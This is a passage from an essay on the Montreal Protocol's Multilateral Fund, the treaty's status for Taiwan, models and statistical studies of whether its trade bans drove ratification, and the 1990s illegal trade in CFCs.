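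Both governments said they would join only if richer countries provided adequate financial help. Developing countries in general were reluctant to accept limits on their growth to solve a problem they had not caused. Few had joined by 1990, so the OECD judges that the grace period and the trade ban together were not enough.

### The London meeting and the Multilateral Fund

Representatives of sixty countries met in London in June 1990 to renegotiate the treaty. Gallagher (1992), who advised the Australian youth delegation there, wrote in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* that the meeting would set the pattern for later environmental negotiations between rich and poor countries. The delegates therefore had reason to think about more than CFCs, since a richer government that agreed to pay for refrigerator factories, for example, might later have to pay for power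 stations.

The parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, at first on an interim basis, to pay developing members' "agreed incremental costs". If a refrigerator factory spends $3 million converting its production lines to another refrigerant, and the new process saves it $500,000, its incremental cost is $2.5 million. "Agreed" means that the country cannot set the amount on its own.

It was hard to estimate these costs for whole countries because nobody knew what the substitutes would cost. A draft UNEP study for the negotiators separated countries that produced CFCs and CFC equipment from those that imported them. Producers had factories to close or convert, while importers mainly needed a different supply and people trained to use it.

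Developing countries also wanted the technology for making substitutes on "preferential and non-commercial terms". They got a promise of "fair and most favourable conditions", which still let companies charge for their patents. But the amended treaty recognises that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations will depend on whether they receive the financial help and the technology. China and India could cite that clause if richer countries failed to provide them.

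For 1991 to 1993 the parties set the Fund's budget at $160 million, with another $80 million to cover China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The extra $80 million came to about four cents per person in the two countries, so it can hardly have been their only reason for joining. They presumably cared more about the principle that richer countries would keep paying the agreed costs throughout the phase-out.

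The payments did grow. The parties agreed $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999, which brought the total for the Fund's first nine years to $1.29 billion. They argued heatedly over the second budget at their meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992. According to the India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*, France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands had not paid all they owed for 1991 and 1992 and were unwilling to promise more. They and some other Western countries wanted to merge the Fund into the Global Environment Facility, a separate fund for environmental projects. They failed, and the parties formally established the Multilateral Fund that winter.

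Developed countries contribute to the fund according to the scale that the UN uses to divide its budget, and they can give up to a fifth of their share as direct aid to a developing country. A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves national programmes and individual projects. It tries to reach consensus, but if it has to vote, a decision needs a two-thirds majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can decide alone how to spend the money.

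By 1997 the World Bank, one of four agencies that carry out the Fund's projects, had a $250 million portfolio meant to eliminate more than 50,000 weighted tonnes, at about $5,000 a tonne. The UN Development Programme's projects cost nearly $8,000 a tonne. Developing countries still used about 200,000 tonnes, so eliminating all of it at these prices would have cost between $1 billion and $1.6 billion. The Fund's budgets were in that range, but the estimate could be low if the easiest projects came first. The OECD thinks more money would have allowed a faster phase-out.

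Payments from the Fund were also slow, especially at first. By June 1997, the UN Development Programme had disbursed $62 million of its $158 million. The OECD also reports that the promise of compensation encouraged some countries to acquire production capacity quickly so that they could claim more for giving it up. The parties also had to negotiate over money each time they tightened the treaty.

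The sources agree, though, that funding was important. Jha and Hoffmann say India joined mainly because it expected sufficient funds. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, examines why China and India ratified and credits the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced the Fund and the terms for transferring technology. The OECD calls the Fund crucial for some countries, particularly those with large domestic economies that could make the chemicals themselves.

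Money for China and India also made the ban more effective against other countries that stayed out. If China and India had not joined, other non-parties could have bought CFCs from them and sold CFC goods to their two billion inhabitants. Once they had joined, the remaining non-parties had few suppliers and few customers. The OECD argues that the Fund brought in enough of the world for the ban to work, and that the ban then made joining the best choice for nearly all the remaining countries. This seems right, but it means that the ban was strongest after the countries that were hardest to persuade had already joined for other reasons.

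Foreign buyers' shift away from CFCs also put pressure on China. Its refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, while the Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology increased their exports. The treaty's ban on refrigerators from non-parties cannot have caused the fall directly, because it did not begin until 1993, when China was already a party. According to the OECD, the experience helped persuade China to bring forward its deadline for ending CFCs and halons from 2010 to 2005.

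### What the grace period and the supply allowance offered

The ten-year grace period was meant to spare developing countries from having to buy early substitutes, which everyone expected to be expensive. They did not even have to freeze their use of the main CFCs until 1999. The negotiators thought the delay would do little extra damage to the ozone layer, since Article 5 countries by definition used little of these chemicals.

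Developing countries feared that as the big producers closed their plants, CFCs would become scarce and the few remaining sellers would charge what they liked. That would have made a long grace period less useful, and developing countries might have built plants of their own, which nobody wanted. The 15 per cent production allowance for developed countries addressed this fear. A country that made 100,000 tonnes in 1986 could continue to make 15,000 tonnes for the "basic domestic needs" of developing parties after its own phase-out.

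The allowance gave countries that imported their CFCs a much stronger reason to join. Developing countries that joined could use CFCs legally for years and had a guaranteed supply, whereas from 1993 the treaty banned its members from exporting CFCs to countries that stayed out. The guarantee mattered less to China and India, which had their own plants, but the grace period still let them expand. China's consumption nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, and India's almost tripled, without either country breaking the treaty.

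The feared shortage never came. By 1997 there were too many CFCs, and some of the surplus reached the illegal market. The delay also had a drawback for the countries it was supposed to help. In 1997 African governments complained that imports of used refrigerators and other CFC equipment kept them dependent on outdated technology, which they would have to replace later. The parties recommended controls on such trade but adopted no binding rule.

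Many developing countries chose to move faster than they had to. Of the 60 with approved national programmes in 1995, 46 had committed to a complete phase-out before 2010. The grace period had still made joining easier for governments that could not have known in 1990 how cheap the substitutes would become.

### Taiwan could not join

Taiwan, whose factories now make most of the world's advanced chips, could not become a party because most governments do not recognise it as a state. A Taiwanese official told the Taipei Times (2009) that Taiwan had nonetheless followed the treaty's rules since 1989.

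Article 4 bans trade with "any State not party to this Protocol". A government that regarded Taiwan as such a state had to stop the trade, but the ban did not apply if the government held that Taiwan was not a state. Trade could then continue even if Taiwan did nothing to control CFCs.

The treaty allowed a meeting of the parties to exempt non-parties that complied with its rules, and Colombia obtained an exemption at the Copenhagen meeting in November 1992. Taiwan would have needed the same approval, but by then the parties included China, which claims Taiwan as part of its territory.

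British diplomats tried to find a way around this. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), a February letter to Britain's mission in Brussels, describes two options they had discussed with other governments at Copenhagen. The parties could have used a clause allowing any additional action the treaty's purposes require, or reached an understanding about Article 4 outside the formal meeting. Then Taiwan raised the issue in a public statement, which ended any hope of Chinese agreement for the foreseeable future. Hogwood, who wrote the letter, noted that a two-thirds majority could in theory have overruled China, but she thought other governments were unlikely to risk China's withdrawal from the treaty over Taiwan.

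### Britain's case for trading with Taiwan

Britain had commercial reasons to care, because Hong Kong, then a British colony, traded CFCs with Taiwan, and British companies owned production plants there. The treaty covered Hong Kong. A British speaking note, *The 1992 Copenhagen Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (1993), records that Britain had included the colony in its own ratification in December 1988 after consulting China.

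The Department of Trade and Industry's *Montreal Protocol*, a letter from January 1993, compares two ways of treating Taiwan. Under the first, Taiwan would not count as a state, so trade could continue. Under the second, it would count as a state outside the treaty, so trade had to stop. The department considered the first the only realistic choice. A ban might hurt British business without doing much for the ozone layer, and Britain could keep pressing Taiwan about its CFC policy while trade continued.

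Fletcher, the official who wrote the letter, also argued from trade law. Taiwan was applying to join GATT as a separate customs territory, a status that does not require statehood. As a member, it could expect equal treatment. If it had adopted the ozone treaty's controls by then, a ban on trade with it would be needless and probably illegal under GATT.

The Foreign Office's lawyers were more cautious. In a legal adviser's minute titled *Montreal Protocol*, Barrett (1993) called the reading behind option (a) legitimate but "rather literal", and not fully in line with the treaty's environmental aims. She also pointed out that Britain could not apply this reading to Hong Kong alone, because if Article 4 did not cover Taiwan, it did not cover Taiwan's trade with anyone. Option (b) also had a serious defect, because if the parties could not agree on an exemption, Taiwan might face an "unliftable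 ban" however well it behaved.

By February the Foreign Office had settled on option (a), which the US State Department also favoured. Hogwood admitted that this had a drawback, because the parties would lose their leverage over Taiwan if the ban did not apply. They could tell Taiwan that they expected it to comply, but would find compliance difficult to enforce. As a partial remedy, Fletcher suggested that if Taiwan's policy fell short, governments could restrict its trade on their own initiative and defend this under GATT's health exception, although the Montreal Protocol would not require them to do so.

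### The European rule on territories

Britain could not decide the matter alone, because European Community law implemented the trade ban. The regulation then in force referred to "non-Parties", without the word "State", and the European Commission considered Taiwan a non-party. Britain wanted the next regulation to copy the treaty's wording.

It did not have to push hard. A March letter from the UK Permanent Representation to the European Communities, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), reports that companies had also lobbied the Commission officials drafting the text. The officials were already proposing to write "State not Party". In June Barrett found the new wording in the draft's articles on imports and exports, but the article on exempting a complying non-party still used the old term. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office asked colleagues to have this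 corrected. The final law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3093/94* (1994), defines a "State not Party to the Protocol" in terms close to the treaty's own.

An article in a later European regulation dealt with the problem more directly. It applies the trade bans to "a territory not covered by the Protocol" as though it were a non-party state. The Commission may lift some or all of the bans if the territory's authorities comply fully with the treaty and submit data to show it.

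This was better than either British option. It kept the pressure to comply, which option (a) gave up, and it avoided a ban that could not be lifted, because the Commission could grant the exemption without a vote involving China. The Europeans also did not have to say whether Taiwan was a state.

Other parties drafted their laws differently. From April 1993, New Zealand banned exports of the chemicals to any "country" that was neither a party nor officially in full compliance. Under the *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Act 1993*, a certificate from the foreign minister was conclusive proof that the ban did not apply to a particular country. The minister could have used such a certificate to let trade with Taiwan continue without a debate about its status.

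### What Taiwan did, and what it gained by it

Taiwan based its controls on the treaty's lists. In 1993 its Industrial Development Bureau issued a regulation on the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol. The Environmental Protection Administration's *HCFCs Consumption Management Regulations* (2016) define HCFCs, the less ozone-depleting substitutes for CFCs, as the chemicals in the relevant group of the treaty's annex. Importers of controlled substances need a permit and a quota, and Taiwan tells the WTO that it needs this system to comply with the treaty.

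Taiwan also accepted a demanding timetable. It began regulating products containing HCFCs in 1994, according to the Taipei Times, and in 2004 it started cutting HCFC consumption to 65 per cent of the 1989 level. The treaty required the same cut from developed countries that year. Taiwan has since extended its rules to HFCs, the greenhouse gases that the Kigali Amendment covers, according to Taiwan Today's *MOENV announces new regulations on HFCs* (2025). *Taiwan, China to Fully Regulate 18 Hydrofluorocarbons Starting 2025*, by ChemRadar, a company that tracks chemical regulation, reports that the new rules permit HFC trade only with places that comply with the Montreal Protocol, which would mean that Taiwan, though not a party, now enforces a version of the trade ban.

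In return, Taiwan kept at least part of its trade. Britain had told Hong Kong that the treaty did not rule out its CFC trade with Taiwan, and the United States read Article 4 in a similar way. It is unclear how much business Taiwan lost in Europe while the Commission classed it as a non-party. Taiwan could not vote on the limits it followed or claim money from the Multilateral Fund, but its officials do attend the parties' meetings. Two from the environment agency and one from the foreign ministry went to the 2018 meeting in Quito and described it in a trip report, 謝, 謝 and 朱 (2018), *出席「蒙特婁議定書第三十次締約國會議」報告*.

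The trade ban may partly explain why Taiwan accepted the rules. Like South Korea, Taiwan had electronics exports to protect, and it issued its regulation in 1993, the year the ban on CFC exports to non-parties took effect. It could not be sure that every government would accept the argument that it was not a state and so fell outside the ban. A good record of compliance also strengthened its case for equal treatment in GATT.

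But Taiwan began to control HCFC products ten years before the treaty banned HCFC trade with non-parties. It also continued to follow the rules although two of the most important parties had concluded that Article 4 did not apply to Taiwan. Fear of the ban cannot fully explain this. Taiwan may have wanted to show that it could meet international obligations like any other government, or its exporters may have needed to meet their customers' standards.

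## Did the bans cause ratification? Models, statistics and the later amendments

The histories of South Korea, China, India and Taiwan make it plausible that the trade ban influenced governments. They do not show how much the ban added to the influence of the money, the grace period and the arrival of substitutes, because a government ratifies only once and may have several reasons for doing so.

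Economists have tried to separate these reasons. Some have modelled when a trade ban would make joining worthwhile, and others have compared ratification dates across countries. The treaty's amendments also provide evidence. The same governments had to decide whether to ratify each one, and the trade bans on countries that didn't ratify were much stronger for some amendments than for others.

### When a trade ban makes joining worthwhile

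The best-known model is by the economist Scott Barrett (not the Foreign Office lawyer Barrett who advised on Taiwan). In a 1997 article, *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements*, he argued that a credible threat to stop trading with outsiders can bring every state into a treaty if a minimum-participation clause lets the states coordinate. The members would then never have to carry out the threat.

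Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, restates the argument using two standard games. Protecting the ozone layer resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does best by leaving the work to others, although all would be better off if every state did its share. A trade ban makes joining the treaty more like a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what most others are doing.

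An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that joining costs a state an amount c, that its trade in the controlled chemicals is worth V, and that parties account for a share s of that trade. If the state stays out, it loses its trade with the parties, which is worth Vs. If it joins, it pays c and also gives up its trade with non-parties, worth V(1 − s). Joining is the better choice when

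Vs > c + V(1 − s), which simplifies to V(2s − 1) > c

With V = 25 and c = 10, the choices look like this:

| Parties' share of the state's trade | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 30 | Stay out |
| 50% | 12.5 | 22.5 | Stay out |
| 70% | 17.5 | 17.5 | No difference |
| 90% | 22.5 | 12.5 | Join |
| 100% | 25 | 10 | Join |

The state joins only if the parties' share is above 70 per cent. A payment of 5 towards its costs lowers that threshold to 60 per cent. The formula leaves out the benefit of a healthier ozone layer, because a small state gets almost all of that benefit whether it joins or not.

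If every state is in this position and the share starts at 20 per cent, nobody joins, and the ban continues to hurt members more than outsiders. Even if the controls cost nothing, a state would gain by joining only if the parties held more than half of the trade. Above 70 per cent, states join, and each new member raises the parties' share, which increases the losses of states still outside.

A state that makes its own chemicals and sells them at home has a low V. If its trade is worth only 8, it will stay out even when every other state has joined, because joining costs 10 and staying out costs at most 8. It would need a payment of more than 2 to join. China and India behaved roughly this way, though their real costs were much harder to calculate.

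### Getting past a low start

A minimum-participation clause helps when few states have joined at the start. Suppose the treaty in the example takes effect only when its parties account for 75 per cent of the trade. Until then, a state that has ratified pays nothing and keeps all its trade. Once the treaty is in force, every state still outside does better by joining.

The state whose ratification brings the treaty into force faces a different choice, between this treaty and no treaty. It will ratify only if it values the protection of the ozone layer, including whatever later members will contribute, more than the cost of joining and the trade it gives up. So even with the clause, the treaty still needs a group of states that want it.

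Under a clause of this kind, the Montreal Protocol could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. If those parties also accounted for two-thirds of a country's trade, then by the formula that country gained from joining as long as joining cost less than a third of the trade's value.

Consumption is only a rough guide to trade. But according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, the early members included all the major producers, among them the United States, France, Germany and Japan. For a country such as Thailand, which imported all its CFCs, the parties' share of supply was therefore high almost from the beginning and did not have to build up from 20 per cent.

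Such a clause achieves less in other models. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, by Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, the states choose the threshold themselves, knowing that each will be tempted to free ride. They agree on one, but only some of them join the treaty.

### Would the members carry out the threat?

A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, since their companies lose customers and suppliers. An outsider that expects them not to enforce the ban has no reason to join. Barrett argues that leakage made the Montreal threat credible, because banning trade stopped CFC production from moving to non-parties and undoing the parties' own cuts.

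The parties' treatment of Russia is some evidence that their threat to ban trade with non-parties was serious. When Russia threatened not to comply with the treaty, they responded with a mostly implicit threat to restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that this worked. However, Russia was already a party, so the episode doesn't show how they would have treated a country that refused to join.

Barrett also thinks that sanctions are acceptable only against free riders. A country might add to ozone depletion but have little interest in preventing it, and forcing it to pay for the treaty would not necessarily be fair. Payments to developing countries dealt with this objection. In his view, such payments do little by themselves to increase how much cooperation states can sustain. They changed the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere.

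A later article, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), is more cautious about using the same method in other treaties. It points out that a punishment usually becomes less credible as it becomes more severe. Members who know they may have to impose it may also weaken the treaty's obligations so that they never have to.

Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, tested the idea in a simulated world economy with two groups of countries that differed in fuel demand and in how much environmental damage they suffered. For some combinations of these differences, the threat of an embargo stabilised a global agreement that would otherwise have collapsed. For others, the threat was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. Barrett's result therefore shows what a trade ban can do under the right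 conditions, which have to be checked case by case.

*Who will win the ozone game?*, another game-theory paper, identifies the Montreal Protocol's ten-year grace period for developing countries as a source of instability. In the terms of the example, c stays low for a decade, then rises to the real cost of the controls, and a government may reconsider its membership. By then, however, almost every other country was a party, so leaving would have been expensive.

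Barrett (2008) says that the parties never imposed Montreal's trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. This is true only in a loose sense. Governments did ban the trade by law from 1990 onwards, and in 1997 those laws still applied to trade with 24 states, but there was very little trade left to stop. One would expect so little trade whether the ban had frightened countries into joining or they had joined for other reasons.

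One way to check whether trade bans cause ratification is to look at other treaties with comparable rules. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, lists the conventions on endangered species and on hazardous waste, and notes that the rules differ considerably in design and implementation. The hazardous-waste treaty, the Basel Convention, forbids its members to trade waste with non-parties, but the United States has never ratified it. Basel allows members to trade with non-parties under separate agreements, so staying out is much less of a disadvantage than it was under the ozone treaty.

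### What the ratification studies measured

If Barrett is right, one country's decision to join should have made others more likely to join. *Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) tested for influence between countries by modelling ratification of the Montreal Protocol as a yes-or-no choice that could depend on a country's trading partners. This design can detect the influence of trading partners, but not the reason for it. A partner may matter because Article 4 would cut off the CFCs it supplies, or because its diplomats and customers are pressing for ratification.

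A yes-or-no variable also loses information, because it treats a country that ratified after one year the same as one that waited until just before the cut-off date. Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa explain in *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of the statistical research on environmental treaties, that most researchers have since switched to modelling how long each country takes to ratify.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, also uses ratification dates. He models ratification as a game in which every government decides in each period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership grows over time. Decisions are "strategic complements" if membership becomes more attractive as others join, which speeds up the treaty's formation, and "substitutes" if governments would rather wait and let others do the work, which slows it down. Wagner estimates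 which effect was present in the Montreal Protocol and how strong it was, then runs counterfactual experiments on the possible mechanisms.

This is closer to what Barrett's theory predicts, but complementary decisions alone would not show that Article 4 caused ratification. Substitutes could have become cheaper as more countries joined and bought them, or governments could have been embarrassed to be among the last outsiders. Either would produce the same pattern of ratification dates. Separating these effects from the trade ban's depends on the assumptions of the counterfactual experiments, because no country ever had the chance to join a Montreal Protocol without a trade ban.

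Bellelli and colleagues also describe studies that compare many treaties. One, of 55 environmental agreements, found that those with precise targets and participation thresholds attracted more ratifications. Another, of 200, found that tighter obligations reduced participation but stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. Treaties that offer financial or technical help also have higher participation. These results fit the view that a treaty can threaten non-parties with penalties and fund new parties without deterring countries from joining. But "enforcement" in this research is a broad category, and a ban on trade with non-parties is an unusual form of it.

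A study of two ozone treaties found that democracies were more likely to ratify them, and later research on other agreements has repeatedly found the same. Any estimate of the trade ban's effect would have to account for this, since democracies also tend to trade more with one another.

### Trade agreements and the speed of ratification

The most detailed published figures concern the amendments. In *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023) examined whether countries that belonged to more regional trade agreements ratified the amendments sooner. They also looked at clauses in those agreements that require members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Montreal Protocol, and found 44 agreements with at least one. The earliest, including the North American Free Trade Agreement, took effect in 1994.

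Their method estimates a hazard rate, which is the chance that a country ratifies in a given year if it has not already done so:

hazard rate = baseline for that year × exp(β₁ × trade agreements + β₂ × ozone clauses + other country characteristics)

If 10 per cent of the remaining countries would normally ratify in a year, a 36 per cent increase in the hazard rate raises that to 13.6 per cent. The estimated increases, with a range for each because the study used two statistical models, are:

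| Amendment | Increase linked to trade agreements | Further increase linked to ozone clauses |
|---|---|---|
| London (1990) | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen (1992) | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal (1997) | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing (1999) | 8–48% | 16–77% |

All the estimates are positive, but some of the ranges are too wide to show how large the effect is. Lundberg and colleagues offer an explanation based on Article 4. A country that has just opened its markets gains most if all its partners have ratified the same amendments, because then the ban does not restrict trade between them.

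The study cannot show how much the ban itself contributed. The ban on a given chemical began on the same date for every non-party, so the model treats any sudden effect of that date as part of the baseline. It measures whether countries with more trade agreements ratified faster. Those countries may have had more to lose from Article 4, but a government that is opening up to the world may also sign trade agreements and environmental treaties at about the same time. The researchers' preferred model accounts for permanent differences between countries, but not for changes of government or policy.

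The study also leaves out the original Protocol, because most countries joined it before trade agreements contained ozone clauses. It therefore does not cover South Korea's decision to join in 1992 or China's in 1991.

Thirty-six of the 44 agreements carried a threat of trade penalties, because members could take a breach of their legally binding environmental provisions to dispute settlement, which could end in trade retaliation. Ozone clauses were associated with lower consumption of CFCs and halons than in agreements without them, but whether a clause was enforceable in this way made no difference. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that most countries were already well within their limits and had no penalties to fear.

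### Two amendments with different bans

The table lists the number of parties to each agreement in 1997 and in September 1999, with the 1999 counts taken from DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000). It also gives the average time countries took to ratify and the year ratification became universal, mostly from Lundberg and colleagues.

| Agreement | Parties in 1997 | Parties in September 1999 | Average years to ratify, developed countries | Average years to ratify, Article 5 countries | Universal by |
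|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol (1987) | 163 | 170 | 4.67 | 6.93 | 2009 |
| London (1990) | 116 | 136 | 4.42 | 7.83 | 2012 |
| Copenhagen (1992) | 72 | 99 | 5.43 | 7.92 | 2012 |

From August 1993, the London Amendment banned its parties from trading carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and the less common CFCs with countries that had not ratified it. Yet the average developing country ratified in about 1998, five years after the ban began. A few countries that took decades to ratify raise this average, and many of the late ones probably used so little of these chemicals that neither the ban nor the controls mattered much to them. Still, more developing countries would probably have ratified by 1993 if the ban had been a pressing threat to most of them.

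The Copenhagen Amendment, by contrast, introduced limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide but did not ban trade in either with non-parties. Article 4, as UNEP publishes it, still contains the paragraph that required the parties to consider such a ban by January 1996. A country that refused to ratify the amendment lost trade only in HBFCs, which hardly anyone used.

Seven years after the London meeting, about 71 per cent of the Protocol's parties had ratified the London Amendment. At a similar point after the Copenhagen meeting, 58 per cent had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment. One would expect this gap if London's trade ban led some extra countries to ratify. However, the London Amendment also set up the Multilateral Fund, which gave developing countries another reason to prefer it.

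The 58 per cent figure is more informative. By September 1999, 99 states had accepted Copenhagen's limits with almost no trade at stake. Some may have expected a trade ban to follow, since the treaty required the parties to discuss one, but they could have waited for the ban before accepting the limits.

### Why ratify without a ban?

DeSombre's account of the chemical industry offers part of an answer. The main producers of ozone-depleting chemicals also led the development of substitutes. American companies expected strict rules at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape them, so DuPont and the industry's lobby group called for international controls. A company with a substitute to sell also had a reason to want its foreign customers' governments to ratify.

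*Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, on the politics of cooling chemicals, describes a similar division among companies. Some, including major American ones, already had patents and expertise in the next generation of chemicals and saw an advantage in the treaty's combination of trade restrictions and subsidies. On this view, the trade ban helped, partly by winning over the companies that lobbied governments inside the treaty.

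Dugoua (2021), who studied whether the treaty stimulated research on substitutes, also reports that production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade. In the invented example, cheap substitutes reduce both c and V, because a country pays less to comply and loses less when others refuse to sell it a chemical it no longer wants. The ban may therefore have become a weaker reason to join as joining became easier.

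### The 2004 ban on trade in HCFCs

The Beijing Amendment of 1999 banned HCFC trade with non-parties from 1 January 2004. This seems a good test of whether trade bans cause ratification, because HCFCs were the common refrigerant in much of the world's air conditioning and governments had four years' notice.

The test is less clear-cut than it looks, because in 2004 the ban could affect only the smaller number of developed countries that had not ratified. Paragraph 9 of Article 4 covers only controls that are "in effect", and developing countries had none yet for HCFCs. In 2003 the parties therefore decided that developing countries would not count as non-parties for HCFCs until their own limits began, then due in 2016. The parties later brought those limits forward and moved the date to 2013.

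Most countries had decided well before either date. The average developing country ratified the Copenhagen Amendment in about 2000, and the average developed country a couple of years earlier.

The date of the ban probably did influence the last countries to ratify. The London and Copenhagen amendments became universal in 2012, just before the ban was due to reach developing countries. The formula implies that a ban would work best on a country still outside at that point, because nearly all of its HCFC suppliers were parties and the first limit on its own consumption was only a freeze. But the Montreal and Beijing amendments did not become universal until 2014, so at least one government missed the deadline.

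### The Kigali Amendment and the ban due in 2033

The Kigali Amendment on HFCs separates the limits from the trade ban even more clearly. The amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019, but its changes to Article 4, which contain the trade ban, do not take effect until 1 January 2033, and only if at least 70 parties have ratified by then. This minimum-participation requirement means that early members do not have to cut off trade with most of the world.

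The Kigali Amendment passed 70 ratifications long ago. In early 2023, Lundberg and colleagues still counted dozens of countries that had not ratified it. When the WTO secretariat counted, about three-quarters of the Protocol's parties had ratified. China and India accepted the amendment in 2021 and the United States in 2022, more than ten years before the ban could block any of their sales.

A ban that starts in 2033 can have some effect now, because a company planning an air-conditioner factory in 2026 expects to run the factory well after 2033 and may ask its government for certainty about refrigerants. But a government that cared only about trade could wait until 2032 to ratify and lose nothing. The countries that ratified in the first few years must have had other reasons, such as funding, concern about the climate, or companies with new refrigerants to sell.

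If the ban has an effect, it should be visible among the countries that still have not ratified as 2033 approaches. There will be few of them, and most of their suppliers will be parties.

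## Illegal trade in CFCs and hidden production

By the mid-1990s, nearly every country that made or used large amounts of CFCs had joined the Montreal Protocol. Around the same time, smugglers began moving thousands of tonnes of CFCs into the rich countries that were ending production. Most of this trade was between parties, so the ban on trade with non-parties did not apply.

Brack and Hayman (2002) argue in *International Environmental Crime*, a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, that the black market in CFCs was a direct result of the treaty. They think the negotiators could have foreseen it and, if they had, would have drafted the text slightly differently.

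### Why people still wanted CFCs, and who still made them

The treaty ended most production of new CFCs in developed countries by the end of 1995, but people there still owned machines that ran on them. In January 1997 about 80 million American cars had air conditioners that needed CFC-12, the main refrigerant, according to the Associated Press' *Government cracks down on CFC smuggling*. Owners could refill them with stockpiled or recycled CFC-12, or pay to convert them. Brack and Hayman say that the substitute chemicals were often cheaper than CFCs, but that adapting or replacing the machines was expensive.

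There were also plenty of sellers. The treaty let developing parties make CFCs until 2010, and China's output grew from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 tonnes in 1996. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a London campaign group that sent undercover investigators to meet the traders, gives these figures in its history of the smuggling, *Crime and Crime Again* (2023). Developed parties could still produce limited amounts for developing ones. Russia was required to stop when the other industrial countries did, but it breached the treaty by continuing production until about 2000.

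An American tax on new and imported CFCs made smuggling more profitable. The tax began in 1990 at $1.37 a pound and had reached $5.35 by 1995, with a further rise of 45 cents due each year. A 30-pound cylinder then sold legally for about $250, including about $160 in tax. A smuggler who charged the legal price could keep the tax portion as well as the ordinary profit.

After American production for domestic use ended, CFCs cost less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico and $13 to $20 on the American black market, according to the Associated Press. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described a man who tried to bring 60 pounds of CFC-12 from Mexico on a Greyhound bus. A one-pound can cost $1.50 in Mexico and could sell for $18 in the United States, so he stood to make at most $990, and he was fined $1,000.

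Europe had no such tax, but the margins there were also large. One German dealer could buy CFC-12 in China for $2 a kilogram and sell it in the European Union as recycled material for $35. Duncan Brack, quoted in Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes*, said in 1996 that the price of CFC-12 had risen twelvefold in the United States since the phase-out but only three- or fourfold in Europe, which had phased it out a year earlier. The magazine took the low European price as a sign of illegal supply, but the American tax may explain part of the difference, which makes the comparison weaker evidence.

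### How large was the trade?

The usual estimate of the illegal trade in CFCs is 20,000 tonnes a year. The OECD in 1997 and the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unfinished Business* (2001) both repeated it without saying who made the estimate or how. It is best treated as a rough consensus among people who followed the trade.

Brack and Hayman cite government and industry estimates that illegal CFC trade totalled 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes in 1995, probably the peak year. They put the upper figure at 15 per cent of world consumption and its value at more than $500 million. That implies world consumption of about 250,000 tonnes, so 20,000 tonnes would have been about 8 per cent.

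Other sources give larger shares. EFCTC, a trade body for European producers of these gases, equates 38,000 tons with 20 per cent of legal commerce in *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, though "commerce" may mean something narrower than consumption. Saoshiro, in *Black market CFCs move South*, puts 20,000 tons at about 20 per cent of global production. That implies world production of only about 100,000 tons, far too low for 1995. Saoshiro seems to compare a mid-1990s estimate of smuggling with production several years later, when legal output had fallen.

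More is known about the flow into the United States. In September 1995, the Roanoke Times' *CFCs Exported Legally, but Smuggled In* reported a private group's estimate of up to 22,000 tons a year, a third of all CFCs sold in the country. Officials had put it at about 10,000 tons the year before. The group was Ozone Action, which worked from export and import documents, according to the article *Holes in the Ozone Treaty*. Such documents can reveal shipments that left one country for another but were never recorded as arriving, though clerical errors can produce the same discrepancy. American authorities estimated that smugglers brought in between 7,500 and 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1994 and 1995.

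### Operation Cool Breeze

The first large enforcement campaign, Operation Cool Breeze, began in Miami and grew into a national programme. It brought together agents of the Customs Service, the EPA and the tax authority with lawyers from the Justice Department. The tax authority had a direct interest because every smuggled cylinder cost the government revenue. Brack and Hayman think the tax on CFCs encouraged smuggling but also spurred the authorities to act against it.

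Many of the Miami cases involved goods in transit. CFCs could legally pass through an American port, untaxed, on their way to Latin America or the Caribbean, where people could still use them. Smugglers declared a destination there, sold the cargo to American dealers and filed papers falsely showing that it had left the country. One Florida shipping company brought in more than 3,000 tonnes this way, and its manager received a five-year prison sentence, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. The Justice Department reported a 57-month sentence in the most serious Cool Breeze case up to January 1997, which was probably this one.

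Other defendants dealt in hundreds of tonnes. In July 1996 Bruce Burrell pleaded guilty to conspiring to import more than 19,000 cylinders, or about 260 tonnes, and admitted evading the excise tax, according to the EPA's *PA Freon Smuggler Pleads Guilty* (1996). Allied Refrigeration, a California company, agreed to pay a $1 million fine after prosecutors charged it with receiving about 18,000 cylinders of Indian-made CFCs that had come through Miami, according to ACHR News' *U.S. Firm Pleads in 'Freon' Smuggling Case*.

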